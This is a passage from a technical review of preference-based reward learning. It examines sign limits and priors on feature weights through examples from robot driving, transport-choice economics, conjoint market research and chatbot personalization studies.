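Engineers need to know the sensible signs before they can flip the features or, like Wilde and Alonso-Mora, assume positive weights. Getting a sign wrong can be worse than setting no limit, because an unconstrained learner could have found the right sign from the answers. For example, Shi and Knox's positive cube is suitable only if larger values are better, but the measurements they suggest for a driving task include trip duration, trip cost and peak acceleration or jerk. If an engineer forgot to flip these, the learner could only reward long, expensive and jerky trips or, at best, ignore those qualities.

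Some features can be given non-negative weights even if the person dislikes them. In *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, Teso, Passerini and Viappiani (2016) describe a way to help people configure products such as laptops. Each option within a category, such as a colour, has its own feature, which is 1 if the laptop has that option and 0 otherwise. Teso et al. require the weights to be non-negative and call this "quite natural". Suppose a buyer's weights for red, blue and black laptops are −2, 0 and 1. Adding 2 to each gives 0, 2 and 3. Every laptop has exactly one colour, so every total rises by 2 and the ranking stays the same.

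The same trick would work for the three features in the slider study that recorded the car's final lane, provided the car always ends in exactly one of those lanes. It doesn't work for time on the road, because that is a single number with no alternatives whose weights could be shifted by the same amount.

Teso and colleagues also have a computational reason for the limit. Their program chooses the weights and the laptops together, so it has to multiply one unknown by another. With non-negative weights, it can replace each of these multiplications with a few linear inequalities.

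If there is time to ask enough questions, the answers can determine the signs instead. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, prove how many queries their method needs to recover all the signs. In each round, the method makes a set of cuts at right angles to one another, and the width of the feasible set shrinks by at least a fixed proportion. Once that width is smaller than a weight's distance from zero, every remaining candidate gives that weight the same sign, so the signs of weights close to zero take the longest to determine.

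The proof assumes that people make no mistakes and that their true weights lie in the starting set. That set comes from "available information or prior judgment", so a wrong initial limit would invalidate the guarantee.

### Weights that sum to one

In decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options with several merits, researchers often require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The set of such weights is called the simplex. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, define their weights this way before asking any questions. The sum fixes the scale, as unit length did earlier, and each weight can be read as a share of the total importance. Ruling out negative weights suits their problem because the features are the decision-maker's own objectives, and a negative weight would mean wanting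 to do worse at one of them.

Making weights sum to one doesn't limit their signs. Wei and colleagues use this rule but allow negative weights, so (1.5, −0.5) is acceptable. Without a sign limit, the rule can also exclude ordinary preferences. In Driver's original features, a driver who cares equally about all four might have weights of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. These sum to zero, so no rescaling can make them sum to one. The engineer first has to reverse the signs of the features with negative weights.

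### Do personal language models use the same limit?

Some recent methods for adapting a chatbot to each user also limit the weights to the simplex, but the limit can mean something different there. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a few scoring functions from many users' choices and gives each user a mixture of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) limits its mixtures in the same way.

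The program learns these functions and the weights together, so nobody has flipped the sign of any function to make higher values better. If some users like long answers and others like short ones, the program can learn one function that rewards length and another that penalises it. Both groups can then have non-negative weights.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 60 users who judged the same responses and often disagreed. With one scoring function, LoRe predicted 50.9% of new choices, close to guessing. Their own method, which allows weights of either sign, predicted 89.0%. With two functions, LoRe reached 88.8%. Non-negative weights on a function and its opposite can express everything that a single weight of either sign can.

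With enough functions, LoRe's limit doesn't exclude any user. It doesn't protect against harmful preferences either. If many users preferred answers that comply with toxic requests, as voters on LMArena did, LoRe could learn a function that rewards compliance and give those users a positive weight on it.

Reversed tastes were rare when Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single function to real choices, with one weight per user. They ran the analysis five times on 200 users, from different random starting points, and only 13 of the 1,000 resulting weights reversed the shared function. The individual weights did not improve predictions.

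Allowing weights of either sign also makes the functions harder to interpret. A program can combine the functions into new ones and adjust the weights so that every prediction stays the same. A negative weight on one function therefore does not show that the user dislikes anything in particular.

LoRe's published accuracy is not good evidence for or against the limit. Eldagla and colleagues found that a formatting error in the released code put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected responses, so the program could recognise them without learning any preferences. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

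In the personal model of *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), the scoring functions are fixed in advance and a higher score is always better, so the simplex has its usual meaning. The weights are also the proportions for blending specialist models, each trained on one of the functions. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows weights of either sign and only penalises large ones. The penalty is the same for 0.5 and −0.5, so it doesn't favour sensible signs.

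### Sensible signs can still give bad trade-offs

A car with a positive road weight won't leave the road without some gain, but it may still leave for a small one. In the road example, with weights of 0.95 on progress and 0.3 on road time, trajectory B, which cuts across the verge, gets a higher reward (1.13) than trajectory A, which stays on the road (1.06).

Such weights are common among those a sign limit allows. The table shows the share of weight vectors that give B the higher reward when every allowed vector is equally likely.

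| Allowed weights | Share that prefers B |
|---|---|
| Length one, any signs | 50% |
| Length one, non-negative | 30% |
| Sum to one, non-negative | 33% |
| Each between 0 and 1 | 25% |

The last three rules allow the same directions but spread probability over them differently, so an engineer who switches between them for convenience also changes the learner's initial assumptions.

To exclude B, the engineer has to limit the ratio of the weights:

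w₂ ≥ 0.5w₁.

This is the same inequality that the driver's choice of A over B implied, so the engineer is again answering a query on everyone's behalf. Bounds can have the same effect. If the progress weight must be between 0 and 1 and the road weight between 0.5 and 1, the ratio of road weight to progress weight can't fall below 0.5.

The limit prevents only trade-offs at least as poor as that one. If traffic were so heavy that the car could complete only half the route by staying on the road, cutting across the verge as in B would gain 0.5 of progress and lose 0.4 of road time. Preventing that requires a ratio of at least 1.25. To stop the car from spending even 1% of its time on the verge, however much progress it gained, the ratio would have to be at least 100. The car would then stand still on the road rather than finish the route with 2% of its time on the verge.

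Someone has to choose the number, which means judging how much delay is worth accepting to stay on the road, the kind of preference the learner was supposed to discover. The number also depends on the units. If the route is 500 metres long and the engineer measures progress in metres, the limit of 0.5 becomes 250, whereas a sign limit would stay the same. More features also mean more ratios to consider, and Driver's four features already form six pairs.

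### Zones drawn on a map

In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), users supply the signs of the weights. Each user marks zones on a factory map where a transport robot should avoid driving, slow down or follow a road. The robot minimises its travel time plus a weight, in seconds, for every segment of a zone that it uses. If an avoid zone has a weight of 20, the user will accept a route through one segment of it that saves more than 20 seconds.

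These are costs, so a penalty has a positive weight and a reward has a negative one. The sizes of the bounds come from the map:

- **Penalties** range from 0 to the time it would take to drive every segment on the map once. At the upper bound, the robot takes any available detour, because no route can take longer than that.
- **Rewards** range from 0 down to just short of minus the time needed to drive the road's shortest segment. Suppose a segment takes 5 seconds and has a reward of 6. Each pass would reduce the total cost by 1, so the robot could keep improving its score by driving back and forth, and there would be no best route.

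Learning starts with every weight at its strictest bound, so the first route follows the user's rules as far as possible. The program then offers alternative routes that break some of the rules. Nearly all the users in the study accepted at least one alternative, and the robot's performance improved by an average of 14% within 20 choices. Many users had evidently drawn stricter rules than they needed.

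The signs of the weights stay as the users set them. The answers can reduce the weight of an avoid zone to zero but can't turn the zone into a reward. This restriction seems reasonable, since the user chose to draw the zone. The weight on travel time is also fixed at one, so the program can't represent someone who likes long trips. This hardly matters for a robot that carries materials, but it might for one that carries passengers.

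### A preference that no answer can restore

Suppose the passenger who likes longer trips has weights of −0.6 on progress and 0.8 on road time, but the car's learner requires both weights to be non-negative. The prior probability of these weights is then zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so it stays zero however many questions the passenger answers.

More answers can push the estimated progress weight towards zero, but this may not change what the car does. Among trajectories that never leave the road, any positive weight on progress, even 0.001, favours the one that makes the most progress, which is the one the passenger likes least.

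Evidence can raise a small probability, but not a probability of zero. If a learner began with a 1% chance that the progress weight was negative, seven answers could make that more likely than not, provided each was twice as likely from someone with a negative weight as from someone without one.

A wrong limit can also be hard to notice. Each query in Shi and Knox's method cuts through the feasible set, so some allowed weights always remain, whatever the person answers. They list this consistency as an advantage, but it also means that this passenger's answers could never contradict the limit.

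A learner that allows for mistakes would treat many of the passenger's choices as errors. When two trajectories differ only in progress, non-negative weights cannot give the slower one more than a 50% chance of being chosen. If the passenger chooses the slower one much more often than that, the limit is probably wrong. An engineer can check by fitting the same answers without the limit and seeing whether the progress weight is clearly negative. With only a few answers, though, the sign may flip by chance.

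The case for a limit is strongest when people largely agree and a mistake could hurt someone, as with collisions. It is much weaker for progress, where a limit would make no one safer and would override the preferences of passengers who enjoy a longer trip.

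## What sign limits did in studies of travellers and shoppers

Economists and market researchers have fitted weights to people's choices for decades, and they often get weights that make people seem to like arriving later or paying more. Some researchers forbid such weights, while others treat them as a sign that something is wrong with the model.

### One distribution for a whole population

Suppose a traveller chooses between a plane, a car and a train that differ in time and cost. Researchers usually apply the logistic rule, extended to more than two options. Older models gave every traveller the same weights. In the mixed logit model, each person has their own weights, which come from a distribution across the population. The probability of one person's answers, as Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, writes it, is

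P(answers) = ∫ P(answers | w) f(w) dw.

This is an average over all the weights a person might have, where f(w) is how common each set of weights is. The researcher chooses the general shape of f, and a program then searches for the mean and spread (standard deviation) that make everyone's answers most probable.

The usual shape is the normal distribution, or bell curve. It has no end points, so it always gives some people a weight with the wrong sign. Their share depends only on the ratio of the mean m to the spread s:

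share with the wrong sign = Φ(−|m| / s),

where Φ(x) is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the weight on travel time has a mean of −1 and a spread of 0.5, zero is two spreads above the mean, and 2.3% of people seem to like delay. With a spread of 1, the share is 16%.

The program can infer that some travellers like delay even if nobody chose a slower trip. If many travellers hardly mind delay and a few hate it, the program needs a wide bell curve to account for the few. Because the curve is symmetrical, widening it also puts some people on the other side of zero, where delay counts as a benefit.

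In *Exercise 3* (Train and Croissant, 2026), 361 electricity customers chose between hypothetical suppliers up to 12 times each. The price weight had a mean of −0.97 and a spread of 0.22, so only about 5 customers in a million would seem to like higher prices. The result is less clear for well-known companies, which one would expect people either to prefer or not to care about. The estimated share of customers who dislike them changes with the assumptions, even though the customers' choices are the same.

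| Assumption about the weights | Share who seem to dislike a well-known company |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution for this weight | 7.8% |
| Uniform distribution for this weight | 7.8% |
| Uniform for this weight, lognormal for two others | 1.4% |
| The same, but weights may be correlated | 0% |

The last model fits the answers much better than the others. An analyst who looked only at the first row might have tried to explain why one customer in thirteen distrusts familiar companies.

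### Can anyone really want a longer trip?

Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2005), in *Estimation of value of travel-time savings using mixed logit models*, consider how analysts should handle travellers who seem to like delay. Governments use the value of saved travel time to decide which roads and railways to build. Analysts calculate it by dividing the time weight by the cost weight, so a traveller with a positive time weight would apparently pay for a slower journey.

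Some people say they enjoy travelling. One commuter told a newspaper that a commute of over an hour was better than a five-minute one because it left time to plan the day and unwind afterwards. Hess and colleagues think such people value something that happens during the trip. Someone may walk to work the long way because it goes through a park, or drive to the shops because a car is more comfortable than a faster bus. If the model has no feature for the park or the comfort, it may give travel time a positive weight. People can appear to like high prices for the same reason, for example when an expensive option carries prestige.

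They also give an argument from economic theory. In the standard theory of how people divide their time,

value of saving an hour of travel = value of an hour of leisure − value of an hour spent travelling,

with everything measured in money. The value of an hour spent travelling can be positive or negative. The theory assumes that a trip takes some minimum time but that people may spend longer on it if they like. Anyone who enjoyed travelling more than leisure would therefore keep travelling until the two were equally attractive. Saving time would then be worth nothing to them, but its value could never be negative. Hess and colleagues accept that the theory may need improving, but think that published findings of negative values are more likely to come from faulty models.

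This argument relies on the traveller being free to prolong the trip. A passenger choosing between two fixed trajectories can't do that, and may prefer the longer one without contradicting the theory. The argument therefore can't justify requiring every passenger in a robot car to have a positive weight on progress.

Hess and colleagues also advise against imposing the sign. A model that forbids positive time weights can't represent the person who walks through the park, so it fits the choices worse and the analyst never learns that a feature is missing. A normal distribution allows positive weights that warn of a missing feature, but it also gives false warnings. They recommend a distribution whose end points are estimated from the data. If the upper end point is at or below zero, nobody in the model likes delay. If it is above zero, the analyst should look for missing features or bad data.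 If positive weights remain, the analyst should rename the weight, because it measures more than time, and avoid using it to value time savings.

### A test with known weights

To compare the distributions, Hess and colleagues needed travellers whose weights they knew, so they simulated the choices. They used the actual times and costs of going by air, car or rail in 4,306 choice situations from a 1989 study of travel between Toronto and Montreal. They drew each traveller's time weight from a normal distribution with a mean of −0.0375 and a standard deviation of 0.0375, and set any positive weight to zero. About 16.5% of the travellers were therefore indifferent to travel time, and the rest preferred shorter trips.

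They then fitted the choices with three distributions. One was normal. Another was the lognormal, which makes the logarithm of a weight normal, so that the weight itself is always positive. (For travel time, the analyst reverses the sign of the feature first.) The third was the SB distribution, which has two end points, a and b:

weight = a + (b − a) × eˣ / (1 + eˣ), where x is normally distributed.

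| Distribution of the time weight | Travellers who seem to like delay | Mean value of an hour saved (Canadian dollars) | Range for the middle 95% | Log-likelihood (higher fits better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0% | 70 | 0 to 192 | |
| Normal | 12.4% | 109 | −76 to 293 | −3,008 |
| Lognormal | 0% | 120 | 7 to 590 | −3,031 |
| SB | 0% | 101 | 1 to 187 | −3,010 |

The normal distribution fitted best, even though it gave an eighth of the travellers a weight with the wrong sign. An analyst who chose the model by its fit would have wrongly reported that those travellers had implausible preferences.

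The SB distribution avoided this error. Its estimated upper end point was so close to zero that Hess and colleagues fixed it at zero. The range for the value of time in dollars also looks almost exactly right, though partly by luck. The estimated lower end point was −0.077, but about 15% of the simulated travellers disliked delay more strongly than that. The model also underestimated the cost weight. Because the value of time is the ratio of the time weight to the cost weight, the two errors nearly cancelled at the top of the range.

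The simulated travellers chose only by the features in the model. The test therefore shows that estimated end points can avoid a false warning, but not that they would give a true warning when comfort is missing from the model. Hess and colleagues cite separate simulations in which leaving out such a factor reversed the sign of a weight.

### The cost of fixing the sign

The lognormal guarantees the right sign but has a very long tail. In a study of parking choices that Hess and colleagues mention, one lognormal weight had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 500. With those values, half the people would have a weight below 0.05 and one in a hundred would have a weight above 58. The few extreme people raise the mean so much that it is far from almost everyone's weight.

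Some researchers instead use a triangular distribution that starts at zero and peaks at the mean. It has no long tail, but it is symmetrical, so nobody's weight can exceed twice the average. Train's objection is that a single number then determines both the average and how much people differ.

The SB distribution is more flexible. Hess and colleagues report that it can imitate a normal or lognormal distribution or have two separate peaks, and that Train and Sonnier got very good results with it in 2004. But the program has to estimate four numbers for each weight instead of two, and for some true distributions, SB gives a badly biased mean and spread.

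Another option is to divide the population into groups, each with its own weights. One of Train's models has 20 groups and seven features, which makes 159 numbers to estimate, including the sizes of the groups. He estimated them from nearly 10,000 choices.

A model with groups can also show who is indifferent. Scaccia and Marcucci, in *Bayesian Flexible Modelling of Mixed Logit Models*, asked 50 people in the Italian town of Urbino about local buses. A single normal distribution gave longer operating hours an average weight of 0.53. With two normal distributions, about 84% of people had an average weight of 0.66, and the other 16% had one close to zero. The smaller group is only about eight people, and its size is uncertain, but it suggests that some passengers don't care about early or late buses, which is more plausible than disliking them.

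### Do order constraints improve predictions?

Market researchers have tested sign limits on real choices. In conjoint analysis, people rate or choose between products that differ in several features, and a program estimates the value of each level of each feature, such as each price. An order constraint is a sign limit on the difference in value between two levels. It keeps the values in the expected order, so that a television is worth at least as much at $300 as at $350.

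Allenby, Arora and Ginter built such knowledge into a Bayesian learner in *Incorporating Prior Knowledge into the Analysis of Conjoint Studies* (1995). Their estimates looked more sensible and predicted better than estimates made without it. The estimates also outperformed those from LINMAP, a traditional method of conjoint analysis.

Five years later, Johnson (2000), of the conjoint software company Sawtooth Software, compared six ways of imposing the order in *Monotonicity Constraints in Choice-Based Conjoint with Hierarchical Bayes*. In his first data set, 352 people made 18 choices among five televisions. Without constraints, 18% of neighbouring levels came out in the wrong order in the estimates for individual people. The figure for price levels alone was 17%. A few people may want a smaller screen or simpler electronics, as Johnson notes, but hardly anyone wants to pay more for the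 same television.

He then tested each method on choices he had held back. There were nine per person for televisions and eight per person in a second data set, in which 326 people chose among computers. The table gives the share of individual choices each method predicted correctly and its average error in predicting the share of people who would choose each product.

| Method | Televisions: choices predicted | Televisions: error in shares (points) | Computers: choices predicted | Computers: error in shares (points) |
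|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 65.5% | 3.22 | 65.9% | 5.97 |
| Make wrongly ordered estimates equal | 65.9% | 3.22 | 67.1% | 5.68 |
| Do the same to every sample from the posterior | 66.4% | 3.31 | 67.6% | 5.42 |
| Discard samples with a wrong order | 63.9% | 3.65 | 65.5% | 5.31 |
| Lognormal | 66.1% | 3.12 | 67.8% | 6.07 |
| Set wrong-signed differences to zero while fitting | 66.4% | 3.12 | 67.0% | 5.60 |
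| Make wrongly ordered levels equal while fitting | 66.5% | 3.19 | 66.9% | 5.50 |

Five of the six methods predicted individuals' choices better than using no constraints in both data sets, but the gains were small. The best method for televisions predicted about 32 more of the 3,168 choices correctly. Johnson's standard error of 0.1 points covers only the randomness of the program, not how much results would vary with other shoppers. For televisions, he also tried several combinations of constraints and reported the one that generally worked best, which may overstate the gain.

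Discarding samples did badly because it left few to use. With constraints on price, screen size and sound, an average of 1,543 out of 10,000 samples remained per person, and 13 people had none. If someone's answers contained no information about the order, about 12 samples would satisfy all the constraints by chance, so those 13 people had probably given answers that contradicted at least one constraint. The other methods would have corrected these people's estimates without revealing the conflict.

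### Why individuals and markets can give different answers

Johnson credits the marketing researcher Dick Wittink with an explanation for the mixed results on shares. Suppose every shopper has a true price weight of −0.2, and the program's estimates vary around it with a spread of 0.5. About a third of the estimates will be positive. Changing these to zero always brings them closer to the truth, and the typical (root mean square) error for one shopper falls from 0.50 to 0.38. But the program corrects only estimates that are too high, so the average estimate falls from −0.2 to about −0.32, and shoppers as a whole seem more sensitive to price than they are.

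When a researcher predicts what one person will buy, the smaller random error matters more than the shift in the average. In predictions for a whole market, the random errors mostly cancel, but the shift remains. *The Cost of Simplifying Preference Models* finds a similar trade-off in conjoint analysis generally. A simple model often predicts better than a complex one, even when the complex one is true, because the complex model's extra parameters are hard to estimate accurately.

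Sawtooth Software's current advice is likewise that constraints generally improve predictions for individuals but sometimes make market predictions slightly worse. The company's *Using Constraints in CVA/HB* adds that researchers should use constraints only where the order of preference is unambiguous, because the same constraints apply to every respondent.

Newer evidence compares ways of imposing constraints. Orme (2024), in *Summary of Van Horn’s Comparison of Utility Constraint Methods for CBC*, describes a test of Sawtooth's method and six alternatives for constraining the utility of price in choices between cruises. When the constrained models predicted the choices of 600 new people, their errors in the predicted shares were all between 3.5 and 3.6 percentage points. The test included no unconstrained model, so it can't show whether any of the constraints helped.

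Johnson thinks that keeping clients' confidence may be reason enough to use constraints, even if they don't improve predictions, because a client who reads that people want higher prices could doubt everything else in the report. Sawtooth's customers used constraints in 30% of their choice studies in the year before Orme's paper.

### When a robot acts on the weights

A robot usually learns one person's preferences, so the results for individuals are the relevant ones. They suggest that a correct sign limit would help, perhaps more than it helped Johnson. Eighteen choices among five televisions can provide up to 42 bits, and his program also used what it had learned from the other shoppers. Fifteen pairwise answers provide at most 15 bits, so more of the wrong signs will come from noise.

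A sign limit that works well enough for predicting purchases may not be adequate for driving. Several of Johnson's methods replace a difference that has the wrong sign with zero. Treating a shopper as indifferent between prices of $300 and $350 does little harm to a sales forecast, but giving zero weight to staying on the road could put a car on the verge.

Predicting held-out choices is also an easier test than planning. The televisions in Johnson's test cost between $300 and $450, like the ones people had already compared, so a wrong price weight could cause only limited errors. A robot may act very differently from the behaviour it learned from, like the arm that spun instead of reaching its target. If a car learned a positive weight on travel time from the passenger who likes longer trips because of the view, circling a car park would earn as much reward as following the coast. A lognormal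 would prevent that mistake, but its long tail could give another passenger such a large weight on saving time that the car would give up almost anything else to save a minute.

An analyst who finds a positive time weight can rename it and leave it out of the cost-benefit calculation, but a car needs some weight on travel time to choose a route. While the car drives with the sign-limited weights, its engineers can look for missing features by fitting the weights again without sign limits. Estimating the end points of a distribution takes choices from many people, so a learner could do it with data from a company's thousands of passengers but not with fifteen answers from one passenger.

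## Prior beliefs about weights from demonstrations, other users and language models

An engineer who expects most passengers to want progress can use a prior that makes a negative weight on progress unlikely without ruling it out. The car then drives briskly for most passengers from the start, and a passenger who likes longer trips can still get a slower ride by answering a few more questions.

### When the answers outweigh the prior

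Suppose the prior odds against a reversed weight are 99 to 1, and people answer correctly 85% of the time. Suppose the two trajectories in each query differ only in the feature concerned, so every answer bears on the sign of its weight. Someone with a reversed weight is then about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as likely as anyone else to give an answer that points to one, so each such answer multiplies the odds in favor of a reversed weight by about 5.7.

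| Answers pointing to a reversed weight | Probability under the 99-to-1 prior | Probability under a sign limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 24% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 0% |
| 4 | 91% | 0% |

An answer in the other direction divides the odds by 5.7, so only the difference between the number of answers in each direction matters. Five answers one way and two the other have the same effect as three answers one way and none the other.

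The same flexibility means that wrong answers can sometimes mislead the learner. If the questions went on indefinitely, about 1 in 180 people with an ordinary preference would at some point have given three more wrong answers than right ones, which is enough to mislead it. A learner that starts from even odds would be misled by just one more wrong answer than right ones, and about 1 in 6 people would reach that point.

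Some priors rule out negative weights as strictly as a sign limit does. *VRM* (2026), a method for training the reward models behind chatbots, uses a Dirichlet distribution, which gives negative weights zero probability. A normal distribution allows them, and one centred 2.3 standard deviations above zero gives them the 1% chance in the example.

### Demonstrations before questions

The prior can come from the person's own behaviour. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, ask the person to demonstrate the task before answering any queries. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, develop the method further. Both turn the demonstrations D₁ to Dₙ into a prior with the same formula:

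prior(w) ∝ exp(β w · (φ(D₁) + … + φ(Dₙ))) × p₀(w).

Here p₀ is the uniform prior over weights, and β sets how much to trust the demonstrations. The person's answers then update this prior in the usual way.

In the road example, suppose the driver demonstrates trajectory A, which stays on the road and completes 80% of the route. With β at 1, this demonstration lowers the chance of a negative road weight from 50% to 23%, and of a negative progress weight from 50% to 28%. The driver's choice of A over B lowered the chance of a negative road weight only to 44% and made the average progress weight negative.

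The formula can fail to show the sign of a weight, or get it wrong. If the engineer records time *off* the road, the feature values of the same demonstration are (0.8, 0), and the formula gives no information about the off-road weight. If the driver had clipped the verge for a tenth of the trip, the values would be (0.8, 0.1), and the prior would slightly favour a positive off-road weight. The full version of the model avoids this by comparing each demonstration with everything else the person could have done, but it takes much more computation. Subtracting each feature's average over the possible trajectories approximates the full version with little computation.

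Palan and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. They chose sensible weights by hand for each simulated user, and a program planned with those weights to produce the demonstrations. The table shows how many queries a learner with a uniform prior needed to match a learner that had seen one demonstration and then asked ten queries.

| Task | Queries after one demonstration | Queries with a uniform prior |
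|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

Three demonstrations were better than one for landing the spacecraft and, in the first ten queries, for driving. For the robot arm, three were worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to lower-quality demonstrations, since the arm is harder to control well. Several poor demonstrations concentrate the prior around the wrong weights, so more answers are needed to correct it.

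Bıyık and colleagues also prove that, under their model, demonstrations should come before queries. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but a learner that has already seen it can choose better queries. In simulations with 100 randomly drawn users per task, this order was consistently but only slightly better.

The evidence from real people is harder to interpret. Fifteen participants trained a physical robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a block, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 queries. They significantly preferred the robot trained with both. No one trained the robot with queries alone, so the study can't show how much the demonstration helped. It does show that demonstrations can mislead, because several robots trained only on demonstrations learned too large a weight on avoiding the block. Those robots didn't try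 to reach the goal when the block stood closer to the arm than before.

People may also demonstrate something other than what they want. The drivers in Basu's study preferred a more defensive style than their own, so a prior based on their driving would put too little weight on caution.

Palan and colleagues also include a demonstration as a third option in the first query. Whichever option the person ranks highest goes into the next query. Every query therefore contains at least one reasonable trajectory, so the person never has to choose between only crashing and driving across the verge. In Driver, with a poor first demonstration, the learner learned as much from ten of these queries as from well over 25 ordinary ones.

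### What other users want

A company could also use its earlier passengers' weights as the starting belief about each new passenger. The study of drivers' moods did this on a small scale by using the same starting belief for every participant.

A simpler method is to fit one reward to everyone's choices and use it for everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) explains that such a reward reflects the preferences of the population. *CoPL* (2025), which tries to learn each chatbot user's preferences from a few choices, points out that a universal model ignores who the user is. If the population's preferences are used only as a prior, a person's own answers can still overrule them, but people with unusual tastes have to give more answers.

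Suppose 5% of passengers like longer trips and the company knows this, so its prior odds are 19 to 1 against a given passenger liking them. People again answer correctly 85% of the time. After each answer, the learner assumes whichever preference is more probable.

| Answers about trip length | Prior odds | Wrong about passengers who like longer trips | Wrong about everyone else | Wrong overall |
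|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | Even | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 19 to 1 | 39% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 5 | Even | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 19 to 1 | 16% | 0.2% | 1% |

Using the prior leads to far fewer mistakes overall, but most of the remaining ones affect the minority. After one answer, the prior still outweighs the response of every passenger who likes longer trips. This happens even though the prior is accurate, so better data about the population wouldn't prevent it. An average score over all passengers would hide the problem.

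If the prior is wrong about a user's preference for trip length, the harm is small and a few more questions correct it. With safety, the majority's preferences may themselves be the problem. If most of a company's passengers enjoyed speeding, a prior based on their weights would make the car drive fast at first, even for a cautious new passenger. Likewise, a prior based on the LMArena voters who punished refusals would apply their preference to the next user.

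### Asking a language model

Researchers have used language models in several ways to supply expectations about a task before anyone demonstrates it or answers a query.

In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model decides which features the robot should consider. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add a feature for distance from the laptop, broaden it to all electronics and remove an irrelevant feature for a bowl. The weights still come from demonstrations and a uniform prior.

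*QuickLAP* uses a language model to suggest a change to each weight when a driver corrects the car and comments on the correction. The model also gives its confidence in the suggestion. If the confidence is high, the weight moves by almost the full amount suggested and the steering has little effect. If it is low, the steering determines the change. In a study with 15 non-expert drivers, this combination recovered the intended weights more accurately than steering or language alone. One driver said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards an obstacle, and the comment kept the learner from drawing the wrong conclusion.

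The method assumes that the language model's suggestions are right on average and that its confidence reflects their accuracy. If the model confidently suggested a weight with the wrong sign, the error would enter the weights almost unchanged. The paper calls calibrating language models an open challenge.

### A prior that allows for neglected features

*Asking Smarter Questions*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, uses a language model more cautiously, as one of two sources for a prior. The robot starts from demonstrations, in which people often neglect some features. It finds the neglected ones with the test that Merker and colleagues had developed earlier, which looks for features that vary suspiciously widely. A language model identifies features that have nothing to do with the task. The prior then treats three kinds of feature differently:

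| Kind of feature | Prior on its weight |
|---|---|
| Well taught | A bell curve with the average and spread that the demonstrations imply |
| Neglected | Flat, so the demonstrations have no influence |
| Irrelevant | A bell curve centred on zero |

To find irrelevant features, the researchers ask the language model about each feature ten times. If most of the replies call a feature irrelevant, the prior for its weight is a bell curve centered on zero, which is narrower when more of the replies agree.

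This prior also improves the choice of queries. It leaves most of the uncertainty in the neglected features, so a robot that selects queries by information gain asks mainly about those features, without any special rule.

The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying either a sharp utensil past a stove and a person, or a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. In each task, four features mattered and four didn't. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the features that mattered. The standard method, used for comparison, took these demonstrations at face value. Each method's score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that its learned weights ranked highest.

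Across all 20 combinations of neglected features, the new prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries, when the teacher had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that only pushed the irrelevant weights towards zero improved less, so much of the benefit came from discarding what the demonstrations seemed to show about neglected features.

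The coffee-task study, in which naming the neglected feature helped 12 people teach the robot, also tested the new prior. The prior alone improved the learned reward about as much as naming the feature alone, and the two worked best together. Naming the feature also made the queries easier to answer. But the researchers had told participants to keep the cup away from the laptop and the person, and had given the method the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore shows that the prior helps a robot recover a known goal when the features are sorted correctly. It doesn't test incorrect sorting or people with unusual tastes.

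In simulations, when the method misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and started with a worse reward, until the answers made up for the discarded evidence.

In a last test, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations had not accounted for the distance to the cat, the new prior kept the knife clear of it, while the standard method still brought the knife much closer after ten queries.

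A flat prior leaves the sign of the weight open, which is a drawback when the neglected feature concerns safety. Before the first answer, a preference for being near the person is treated as just as likely as a preference for keeping away. The average weight is zero, so a planner that used it immediately would ignore the person. Yet the language model had selected the feature as important, under instructions to select features only if ignoring them "would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome". The researchers could also have asked the model which direction was better and given that sign favourable prior odds. Odds of 99 to 1 would be equivalent to slightly less than three answers at 85% accuracy. The robot would need about that many fewer answers if the chosen sign was right, and about that many more if it was wrong.

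### A walking robot that earned reward for standing still

A prior can also take the form of a complete reward function. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with a reward from an engineer, a language model or demonstrations. They leave it fixed and train a neural network on pairwise choices to correct it:

learned reward = prior reward + correction.

For one task, GPT-5 was given the code of a simulated two-legged walker and asked to design a reward for walking. Its reward included the right terms, for forward speed, an upright body and body height, but added them together. The simulator's true reward multiplies posture by a term that depends on speed, so good posture earns little without movement. A walker that stands still with perfect posture gets half the maximum under GPT-5's reward but only a sixth under the true one.

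Starting to move also adds little, because GPT-5's speed term is a narrow bell curve around the target of one metre per second. Going from a standstill to a quarter of that speed raises the total by about 0.01 out of 2. Early in training, almost all the available improvement comes from standing up straight.

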